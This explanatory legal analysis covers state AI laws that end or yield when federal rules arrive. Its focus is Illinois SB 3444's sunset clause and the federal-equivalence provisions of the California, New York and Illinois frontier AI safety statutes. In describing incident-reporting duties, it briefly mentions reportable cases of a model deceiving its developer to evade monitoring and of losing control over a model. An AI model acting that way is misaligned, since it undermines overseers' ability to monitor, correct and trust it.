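# Sunset-on-preemption clauses: state AI rules that end when the federal government acts

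## How state law gives way to federal law, and what a sunset-on-preemption clause adds

A sunset-on-preemption clause in a state law ends that law, wholly or partly, once the federal government acts on the same subject. Several US states have such clauses in their laws on recycling old televisions and computers. In February 2026 one appeared in a bill on frontier AI, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable models, which current state laws define by the computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations).

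The clauses matter because the states have acted before Congress. In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, a transparency law for the largest AI models. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. If they do pass a law, what happens to the state rules will depend partly on the federal text and partly on the states' own acts. State duties could end before any federal duty starts, or a weak federal rule could become the only rule.

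### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which allows it to displace, or preempt, state law. The Congressional Research Service's legal primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes cases where the text of a federal law explicitly overrides state law from cases where courts infer the override.

Express preemption rests on the words of a federal statute or regulation. Federal pesticide law, for instance, forbids states to require labels that add to the federal ones or differ from them. Courts can find field preemption without such words, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. Pennsylvania once made foreign nationals register with the state, pay a fee and carry an identification card. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that federal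 law preempted these requirements because Congress already had a complete registration scheme. Conflict preemption covers state laws that make it impossible to obey both governments, or that obstruct what Congress set out to do. The Court has illustrated impossibility with a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. The state ban would be preempted because no avocado could satisfy both rules.

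In all these cases the outcome depends on what Congress intended, which courts determine statute by statute. Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. A state may therefore wait years to learn how much of its statute a new federal law has displaced.

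Preemption also varies in whether it allows states to have stricter rules than the federal one. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, so it displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, cites the Clean Water Act, under which states may set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones and have done so. Ceiling preemption displaces stronger state rules too. For example, once a federal safety standard for cars is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical.

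Either way, federal law displaces state law only within its own scope. The same pesticide statute that bars state labels lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and in 1991 the Court read that permission to cover local ordinances. The limit applies even when federal law occupies a whole field, as it does with nuclear safety. In 1983 the Court upheld a California statute that held up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel. The statute survived because the state's reasons were economic.

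### Clauses that end the state law itself

In a sunset-on-preemption clause, the state legislature itself decides what ends and when by naming a trigger, the federal event that activates the clause. Triggers can differ widely, as they do in the electronics recycling laws.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *115A.1330 Limitations* (2024), a clause that dates from 2007, makes the state's recycling sections "expire" once federal law establishes a collection and recycling programme for all household video displays, regardless of that programme's quality. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70A.500.330 Federal preemption* voids the whole chapter, but only if the national programme "substantially meets the intent" of the state's, including its financing. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§339D-12 Federal preemption* applies nearly the same test but ends only one part of its chapter.

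California made the federal trigger much harder to reach. CDTFA's *Chapter not to be implemented under certain circumstances* (2026), from the state tax agency's law guide, requires a federal programme that covers the same devices, pays the state at least as much as its own recycling fee would raise, and prohibits exports that endanger health or the environment. These conditions have evidently not been met, since CalRecycle's *Electronic Waste Management* records that the state programme expanded on January 1, 2026, to include products with built-in batteries. The California clause is therefore useful as a drafting example, but it offers no evidence about what happens when such a clause is triggered.

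An equivalence clause resembles a sunset-on-preemption clause, but it leaves the state duty in force. It lets a firm meet that duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has found at least as strict. A firm that stops complying with the federal standard has to meet the state one directly. The frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois contain provisions of this kind.

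A federal sunset is an expiry date on preemption, after which states may regulate again. A sunset-on-preemption clause does the reverse, ending state rules when the federal government acts. Duke University's one-page guide to preemption (2022) lists sunsets among the less common provisions and cites a section of federal securities law. A recent proposal for a federal sunset is the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

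Vermont's recycling programme has no automatic sunset. If a new federal recycling law passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *§ 7563. Limitations* would require a state agency to judge whether the federal solution is "equal to or better than" the state programme and to report its findings. The programme would keep running while the legislature decided what to do.

### Displacement leaves the state text alive

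Suppose a state act requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents, hire an outside auditor and protect whistleblowers. Congress then passes a law that requires only a safety plan and expressly lets states go further. Ordinary preemption would leave the state act almost entirely intact, because the federal law sets only a minimum. But if the state act contains a clause that ends it whenever federal requirements overlap with its own, the whole act ends, including the incident reporting, audit and whistleblower rules that federal law would have let the state keep.

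The difference grows if the federal law later ends. The leading authority is *Tua v. Carriere*, an 1886 U.S. Supreme Court bankruptcy case. Louisiana had had an insolvency law since 1817. The national Bankrupt Act of 1867 suspended that law, and Congress repealed the act with effect from September 1878. In 1884 the surviving partners of a New Orleans firm surrendered its assets under the Louisiana law. A creditor who had seized some of the assets argued that the law was void because the state had enacted it while the federal act was in force.

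The Court rejected both the history and the logic of the argument. The Louisiana law predated the federal act, was suspended while that act was in force, and took effect again when the act was repealed, without a new vote in the legislature. The Court added that even passing a state law while the federal act was in force amounted to providing that it would take effect when the federal act ended. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to Massachusetts in *Butler v. Goreley* (1892). Both decisions concern insolvency, and a modern court could distinguish them, but little in their reasoning depends on that subject.

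A state act that has ended under its own terms probably leaves no such dormant text that could take effect again. The usual state rules on repeal weigh against revival. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *5 ILCS 70/3*, repealing a repealing act does not revive the original act. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 9607* requires express words for revival, with a narrow exception for laws whose expiry date the legislature changes in time. These rules apply only by analogy, because a federal trigger is not a state repeal.

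Whether the state law revives if the federal law later ends would then depend largely on the clause's wording. Hawaii's "deemed repealed" fits most closely with the ordinary rule against revival, and "expire" and "void" also suggest that the state law would not return. California's recycling clause instead directs two state agencies not to implement the chapter if a qualifying federal law takes effect, which one could read as a pause that lasts only while the federal law is in effect.

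| Federal event | State act with no sunset clause | State act with a clause that ends the whole act |
|---|---|---|
| Congress sets a floor | Weaker state duties yield; stronger ones stay in force | All duties end, including the stronger ones |
| Congress sets a ceiling | State duties within the federal law's reach yield; the rest stay in force | All duties end, including those outside the federal law's reach |
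| Congress later repeals its law | Displaced duties return to force | Nothing returns unless the text provides for it or the legislature votes again |

The last column assumes that the federal law triggers the clause. Legislators can also write protection for the opposite case, in which a federal rule ends. California's appliance rules automatically adopt as state law any federal efficiency standard that is repealed or becomes invalid, according to LPDD, a project on climate law.

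### Why a legislature would agree to this

The recycling clauses contain no statement of motive, so the reasons have to come from the wider debate about who should regulate.

One reason for such a clause is interim protection. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argues that state lawmakers moved quickly on AI because they had watched Congress fail for years to pass a privacy law. A legislator who thinks federal rules are coming and would be better can accept an end date in exchange for some protection now.

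The clause also makes a bill easier to pass. Developers complain about the cost of complying with many state laws at once, and a promise to withdraw in favour of a federal rule weakens that complaint. People outside industry also want common rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls harmonisation across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. A sunset clause only partly achieves that harmonisation. It removes an overlap between state and federal law once Congress has acted, but until then it does nothing about differences among the states.

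Finally, a state may want to prompt Congress to act. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, observes that states sometimes legislate to force federal intervention or to show that an approach can work. It finds that federal regulation is most likely when industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule.

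A sunset clause gives industry a reason to support a federal law, even a very weak one if the trigger contains no test of strength. A weak federal minimum would otherwise leave the state's stronger rules in force and gain a developer little, but under such a clause it is enough to end them. The clauses in Washington and California weaken that incentive considerably by requiring a federal programme that measures up to the state's.

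### Coverage gaps and baseline lock-in

Both of the outcomes to fear from a sunset clause need definitions tight enough to check against real cases.

A coverage gap is the period between the day a state duty stops binding anyone and the day firms must comply with a comparable federal duty, which may be well after the president signs the bill. Suppose Congress enacts an AI law on March 1, 2027, with duties that begin on September 1, 2028. A clause that ends the state duty on enactment would leave a gap of eighteen months, while one that ends it when the federal duties begin would leave none. A clause that ends it when the federal law "takes effect" falls somewhere between, because a statute can take effect at once and still leave an agency to write the rules that firms must follow.

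The gap has to be measured separately for each duty. A federal law may replace the state's safety plan requirement within a year but never include incident reporting. The gap for incident reporting would then have no end date, which an average across the two duties would hide.

Federal law can also cause gaps. The federal law on appliance efficiency, *42 USC 6297*, barred most state efficiency rules for covered products from March 17, 1987, until a federal standard for each product took effect, with exceptions for some earlier state rules. The first step in studying a historical gap is therefore to establish whether a state clause or a federal one caused it.

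Baseline lock-in occurs when a weak standard persists because the rules that could have exceeded it are gone or barred. Testing for it starts with comparing the surviving rule and the displaced one on which companies they cover, what those companies must do, who can enforce the rule and what the penalties are. If the surviving rule is weaker, it is lock-in only if stronger state rules are unavailable, so a weak federal floor with tougher state laws still in force above it does not count.

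Under a federal ceiling, states cannot set stricter rules. If a federal floor triggers a sunset clause, the state loses its statute but keeps the power to pass it again. Whether the legislature would do so depends on politics. The original majority may have gone, and firms that have adjusted to the federal rule will oppose a return to the old one. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that early governance choices can create lasting path dependence, citing the early internet as an example.

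A weaker rule is not always worse, and comparing the two doesn't show whether it is. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, Congress had barred such state rules and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a "far weaker federal standard". By the test above, this may be a case of lock-in. But Fu and Phillips-Robins also report a broad expert consensus that the foods posed no additional risk, and a worry that prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Readers who share that view will see the weaker standard as a correction.

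### How often Congress leaves nothing in place

In the most extreme form of preemption, which some scholars call null preemption, Congress displaces state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. The AI moratorium of 2025 would have done this for ten years. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, describes it as "barren of substitute oversight". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

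Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from history that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". They say that working out the federal rule often helps Congress decide which state powers to remove. They also read Supreme Court precedent as requiring a bar on state law to come with a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

The study gives no count, however. It is a qualitative reading of selected technologies, including aviation, nuclear power, car emissions and food labels, and at least one of its own cases fits the rule poorly. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and at the same time barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services". The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters of AI preemption cite, also fits poorly. Alvarez describes it as a narrow ban on state taxes on internet access, with its own sunset. "Typically"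 seems fair, but a stronger claim would need a count.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also find that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area, which may matter more to a state drafting a sunset clause. Congress usually reserves some parts for itself and leaves the rest to the states, or lets federal and state law overlap. If a federal AI law follows that pattern, ordinary preemption would leave much of each state act in force, but a clause that ends the whole act on any overlap would end that part too.

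## The Illinois bill that would have ended once federal rules overlapped

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 contains the plainest sunset-on-preemption clause yet proposed for frontier AI. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed the bill on February 4, 2026. The clause is a single sentence near the end of the bill. Most of the rest of the bill covers when victims of an AI catastrophe can sue the company that built the model.

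### What the bill offered developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

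A model counts as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that relayed reporting by Wired, that definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

To qualify for the shield, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol summarises how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds and safeguards it uses, how it protects the model from theft, and how it would monitor the model in use. The report summarises the test results. Developers could redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

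These conditions were less demanding than they look. The bill requires adherence only "prior to the release", so a developer that later dropped its monitoring would apparently keep the shield unless its conduct was reckless. Neither publication condition applies if the developer foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had proposed a similar idea to California's governor six months earlier in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

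The thresholds also produce an odd result. Ninety-nine people injured by a careless developer's model could sue for negligence, but a hundred could not.

The bill contained no fines. A developer that published no safety documents would break no rule but would not get the bill's protection from lawsuits. The only violation named in the bill is a false or misleading certification to the state attorney general about a federal testing agreement. Ending the Act would therefore remove very few duties, and would mainly end the arrangement in which companies got protection from lawsuits in return for publishing safety documents.

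### Section 25(a), word by word

Under Section 25(a), the Act "shall no longer apply" once a federal law or regulation is in place that would "establish overlapping requirements for developers of frontier models". Nearly every part of this wording is open to interpretation.

The sunset clause begins with "This Act", so federal rules that overlapped with one item in the safety protocol would end the whole Act, including the transparency report requirement and the liability shield.

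"Shall no longer apply" makes the ending automatic, with no vote or official finding. But it isn't quite the language of repeal. The text would stay on the books, and a developer could argue that it was only dormant and would apply again if the federal rule went away. However, "no longer" ordinarily means from then on, and the bill has no revival provision. The Illinois rule against reviving repealed acts doesn't settle the matter.

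The clause applies once the federal government "enacts a law or adopts regulations". Congress enacts a law when the president signs it, and an agency adopts a regulation when it issues the final rule. Firms may not have to comply with either until years later. An agency could trigger the clause under its existing powers, without Congress ever voting on state AI laws. A voluntary testing agreement or an executive order would probably not count, since neither is a law or a regulation.

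The word "establish" gives some support to a later date. One could argue that a rule establishes no requirements until somebody has to obey it, or that a statute telling an agency to write rules establishes nothing until the agency has written them. The second argument seems stronger, because "enacts" and "adopts" both refer to the moment of decision.

The hardest word to interpret is "overlapping". The clause sets no minimum, so a small overlap between the two sets of rules could be enough. The next subsection accepts compliance with another state's framework only if that framework is "substantially similar". Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words side by side, so "overlapping" probably demands less than substantial similarity. The federal rule also does not have to be as strict as the Illinois one.

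The sentence also omits what the federal requirements must overlap with, presumably the protocol and the report. A developer might object that a federal mandate cannot overlap with these because they are conditions of a voluntary bargain, but Section 10 calls them "requirements", which weakens the objection.

Finally, the federal rule must be for "developers of frontier models", and Congress may define that term differently from Illinois. PPC Land notes that the European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. If Congress chose 10^27, its law would cover only some of the developers that Illinois covered. The clause has no provision for ending the Act only for the developers under the federal law.

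The bill doesn't say who decides whether a federal rule has met the test. Elsewhere, though, it lists three things that a federal testing agreement must do and tells companies to certify the agreement to the attorney general. The Illinois Senate has also shown that it can write a test based on how strong federal rules are. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to stop the state's pollution board from using a fast-track procedure to copy federal rules weaker than the state's own.

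### A federal rule that covers only incident reports

Suppose the Act had passed and was in force. On March 1, 2027, a federal agency adopts a rule that requires frontier developers only to report serious safety incidents. Developers must comply from March 1, 2029.

SB 3444 may not overlap with a federal incident-reporting requirement, because it did not require incident reports. The closest it came was a line in the developer's protocol describing how the developer would monitor its deployed models for critical harm and respond to it. A court would find an overlap there if it looked for a shared subject, but not if it looked for the same duty in both texts.

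| How a court reads the clause | When the Act ends | Position from March 2027 to February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared subject is enough, and adoption is the trigger | March 1, 2027 | No shield, no state reason to publish, no federal reports yet |
| A shared subject is enough, but the federal duty must bind firms | March 1, 2029 | Shield and its conditions continue |
| Both texts must impose the same duty | Not because of this rule | Shield and its conditions continue |

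The first reading fits the wording best. Under it, neither the Illinois Act nor a working federal rule would be in force for two years. The gap for safety protocols would have no end date, because the federal rule never requires them. Incident reports would not, strictly speaking, have a gap, since Illinois had never required them.

The practical loss might be small because California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and this federal rule might leave those laws in force. The same clause would do more damage in a state act with real duties and penalties.

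A judge would most likely decide whether the Act had ended, and only after a disaster. If a model helped someone release a pathogen in 2028, for example, the victims might sue the developer in Illinois. The developer would rely on the shield, and the victims would reply that the Act ended in March 2027. The developer would then have to argue that the state law was still in force because the federal rule was too slight to have ended it. Either side could ask a court for a declaration earlier, but courts generally require a live dispute first. Meanwhile, companies would have to decide whether to keep publishing protocols without knowing whether the shield still existed.

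The date of the harm also matters. If the pathogen had been released in February 2027, the developer could cite the state's general saving statute, which preserves rights that accrued and claims that arose under a former law before a new one takes effect. The statute applies only by analogy, because no new Illinois law would have ended the Act. A harder case is a model released in January 2027, with all its documents in order, that causes harm in 2028. The developer met the Act's requirements while it was in force, but the victims had no claim until after it ended. SB 3444 had no saving clause of its own to settle this.

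### Whom the clause would favour

When the Act ends, ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, applies again. Victims could then sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, without having to prove intent or recklessness. They might also argue for strict liability, which requires no fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. It is unsettled whether courts would put frontier AI in that category. Even under negligence, victims would be much better placed than under the bill.

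The clause could therefore hurt the companies the bill protected. Under ordinary preemption, a federal rule on incident reports that did not address liability would probably leave a state liability shield in force, but Section 25(a) would remove the shield anyway.

Developers usually have an incentive to welcome even a very weak federal law. SB 3444 would reverse that incentive, because they would lose their protection under the bill if such a law was silent on liability. They would benefit more from seeking a federal law that included its own shield or barred state lawsuits, and from resisting a minimal reporting rule. If they got the law they wanted, they would lose nothing when the Illinois Act ended, while the public would lose the safety documents without regaining the right to sue.

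### Who wanted the bill, and what became of it

Cunningham presented SB 3444 to a Senate subcommittee on April 9 as an initiative of OpenAI (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill. According to PPC Land, the argument was that a patchwork of state requirements would create friction without making anyone much safer, but that state laws could help if they "reinforce a path toward harmonization with federal systems". A clause that ends the state law when federal rules arrive fits that aim well.

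Opponents objected to the liability shield. Anthropic called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that companies would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited the group's own poll, in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the poll question left out the conditions attached to the shield, so the result is weak evidence of how respondents would view the bill's actual terms.

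Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting liability for catastrophes, but the nuclear industry also has strict liability, shared insurance pools and close regulation. PPC Land reports that the pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. SB 3444 had no equivalent, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested that compulsory insurance would be a better place to start.

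By mid-April Cunningham was telling Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May OpenAI disavowed the shield as well. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and to emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the shield. This explanation is strained, because the shield was the bill's main provision. Without it, and with no penalties in its place, developers would have had no legal reason to publish anything.

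The bill never reached a floor vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the Senate extended the bill's March 27 committee deadline three times, and the bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 under Rule 3-9(a). Under an older version of that rule, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, bills that miss their deadline go back automatically. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. The reported objections were to the shield, so the bill's failure is poor evidence that Illinois legislators disliked sunset clauses.

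Cunningham had meanwhile moved on to a package of eight AI bills. "From our observation, not much is happening at all in Washington," he told Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. The package's main frontier AI bill was SB 315, which came out of negotiations that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies supported it, although *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that they would still prefer a single federal rule. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman, and it is the transparency law that Pritzker signed in July. SB 315 has an equivalence clause instead of a sunset clause. A developer that fails to meet the designated federal requirements still violates Illinois law, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

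## Federal-equivalence provisions in California, New York and Illinois

The three states that have enacted frontier AI safety laws allow for action by Congress through equivalence clauses, which leave the state duties in force, rather than through a sunset clause like the one in SB 3444.

### The three statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train frontier models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

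Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. These include a catastrophe that a model helped cause, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury. They also include cases where a model deceives the developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

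New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same template. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), although its framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York is the only one without whistleblower protections.

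California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require developers to warn the relevant authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

### How federal compliance comes to count

The procedure begins when a state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The agency is the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois, which must consult the attorney general. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report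 to the state.

A developer that wants to use the designated standard then files a declaration with the agency. Developers that don't file stay under the ordinary state rule, so two companies in the same state could report the same kind of incident to different governments on different deadlines.

After the declaration, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law. Suppose a designated federal rule requires a report within five days, and a large developer that has chosen to use it reports a serious loss of control after three weeks. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million even if no federal agency acted. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The listed penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer could break the reporting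 rule without facing them.

The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state rule. None of the three statutes sets a minimum period for following the federal rule.

### What each state would accept

California and New York accept compliance with federal rules as a substitute only for state incident reporting. State rules continue to govern safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks unless federal law preempts them.

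The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the incident-reporting duty and the duty to send summaries of internal risks, but the equivalence clause names only the incident-reporting duty. New York also requires a developer that uses a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its Office of Emergency Services might never see the reports of a developer that has switched to the federal standard, even though the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

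In Illinois, a developer can comply with "this Act" through a federal standard, but the standard must meet two additional requirements. It must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act, and it must require independent audits at least about as demanding as those in Illinois. The federal audits must cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment, while the Illinois audit checks compliance only with the section on frameworks and transparency.

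It is less clear how much of the Illinois act a qualifying federal standard would replace. Read literally, "this Act" includes the whistleblower protections and the annual disclosure statement, which are not part of the tests for a federal standard. On that reading, a federal law with strong audits but no whistleblower rules might excuse a developer from the Illinois whistleblower protections. But the developer counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, which supports a narrower reading. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's alert, takes that view, describing compliance with the "corresponding requirements". The narrower reading seems better, since the literal one would remove state duties without anyone having compared them with federal ones.

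| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| Is designation compulsory? | No ("may") | No ("may") | Yes, if a standard qualifies ("shall") |
| State duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Reporting, framework and audits; possibly the whole act |
| Must the state receive copies of federal reports? | No | Yes | No |
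| If the standard stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must issue updated guidance |

The same federal rule could therefore qualify as equivalent in one state but not another. If Congress required incident reports within ten days, California could accept the rule, but New York and Illinois would have trouble treating it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. A 72-hour federal rule without audits could satisfy California and New York but not Illinois. A federal programme that only tested models for hacking ability would not qualify in any of the three states, because it would have no standard for reporting incidents.

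### If the federal standard weakens

In California and New York, the agency "may" designate a federal standard, but it "shall revoke" the designation once the conditions are no longer met. Developers that had relied on the federal standard would then have to follow the state rule again, with no legislative vote required.

The duty to revoke also protects a state that wants to raise its own standard, because the federal rule is compared with whatever the state currently requires. If California shortened its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, a federal ten-day rule that had qualified would probably stop qualifying, and the office would have to withdraw its designation.

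In Illinois, by contrast, the agency "shall" designate a federal standard that meets the conditions, which might let a developer sue to demand a designation. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes all three statutes as leaving broad discretion to state officials. That description fits California and New York better than Illinois, where officials have discretion mostly in judging what counts as equivalent.

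The Illinois text has weaker provisions for ending a designation. If the conditions are no longer met, the agency must "issue updated guidance documents on its website", but the Act does not mention revocation. In California and New York, a developer's protection ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation. The Illinois clause lists only the developer's withdrawal, so a developer could argue that it may keep using a federal standard that Congress has since severely weakened.

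The argument would probably fail, because the clause protects compliance with a "designated" federal standard, and a standard the agency has removed from its website is no longer designated. But the legislature could have removed the doubt by copying the sentence in the other two statutes.

### Where a gap could still open

An equivalence clause removes the largest danger of a sunset-on-preemption clause because the state duty remains. In the earlier example, Congress enacts a federal law on March 1, 2027, but its duties begin on September 1, 2028. Under a clause like the one in SB 3444, the state law could end on enactment, eighteen months before the federal duties begin. Under California's statute, developers would keep reporting to the state during that period unless the Office of Emergency Services designated the federal law early.

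Even an early designation might not cause a gap, because a developer that chose the federal standard would have to meet it as a condition of state law, arguably before federal law required it to. The developer might reply that it had nothing to comply with because no federal requirement was yet in force. The office could avoid this dispute by waiting to designate the standard until the federal duties had begun.

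If an agency is slow to designate a good federal standard, developers have to report twice for a while, which costs them money but leaves no incident unreported. If it is slow to revoke a designation after the standard has weakened, developers can follow the weaker rule until it acts. None of the statutes sets a deadline for revocation. In California and New York, the agency has to adopt and revoke designations by regulation, which is likely to take longer than changing a web page.

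An agency could also designate the wrong standard to begin with by misjudging what is "substantially equivalent," particularly where federal and state definitions of an incident differ. A federal rule might have a shorter deadline than California's but cover only cyberattacks, leaving out models that deceive their developers. An official who compared only the deadlines would call the federal rule stricter. New York's office could more easily notice that certain kinds of report had stopped arriving because it would receive copies, while California might have to learn this from federal officials.

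Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, whereas California's act relies on an emergency office that is new to judging AI regulation. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which California's act does not do.

All three states accept federal guidance as well as binding law. This looks like the most obvious weakness, because guidance ordinarily binds nobody and the issuing agency can often withdraw it quickly. But once a developer chooses to follow a designated guidance document, failing to meet its standards violates state law, so the guidance in effect binds that developer. Vague guidance remains a problem, since a document that recommends "timely" reports would be hard to enforce and should not pass as equivalent to a 72-hour deadline.

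Outside its equivalence clause, California's act also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a federal agency hired a company to run a model on secret work and the contract forbade disclosing any failure, the company might not have to report an incident to the state. The exception covers only the conflicting duty, but a federal agency could trigger it by signing a contract, without any law or public rulemaking.

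### Implied preemption and an express ban

The clauses may also help the state laws survive in court. Morrison Foerster calls them a possible "safety valve" that makes implied preemption less likely. In a conflict preemption case, for example, if a developer can satisfy the state by following the federal rule, it is hard to show that the developer cannot obey both governments. It is also harder to argue that the state is adding a needless burden.

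This protection covers only part of each statute. In California and New York it does not cover the framework and transparency duties, which a developer could still challenge as obstacles to a federal scheme. It is also weak while a designation is pending, because developers get no relief until the designation is made. It offers little protection against field preemption. If a court decided that Congress had taken over the whole subject, it could treat the state's power to punish breaches of the federal standard as another intrusion on that field.

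An express federal ban would defeat the clauses. If Congress forbade states to enforce laws on the development of frontier models, states could no longer enforce the reporting duty, and a clause offering another way to meet that duty would have no effect. They would also lose the power to penalise breaches of the federal standard. This would be true even if their rules matched the federal ones, unless Congress exempted matching rules. If the ban came without a federal standard, the agencies would have nothing to designate.

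The statutes would still be in a better position than SB 3444 if the ban later ended. California's act provides that it "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This resembles a sunset clause, but only the preempted parts of the act would stop applying, and the rest would continue. Under the old bankruptcy cases on suspended state laws, the displaced duties would probably return if Congress lifted the ban.

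By January 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^27 operations, the department could recommend the same figure or explain why that figure would leave out too many dangerous models. The legislature would then decide whether to change the definition.

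### OpenAI's case for harmonisation

OpenAI had asked California for a much broader form of equivalence. In the August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed that the state treat developers as compliant once they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models.

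Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would add cost without much benefit. He also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state "simply cannot do", such as those that need access to sensitive information and national security expertise, so a state that cared about safety should give companies a reason to work with those bodies. He added that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them.

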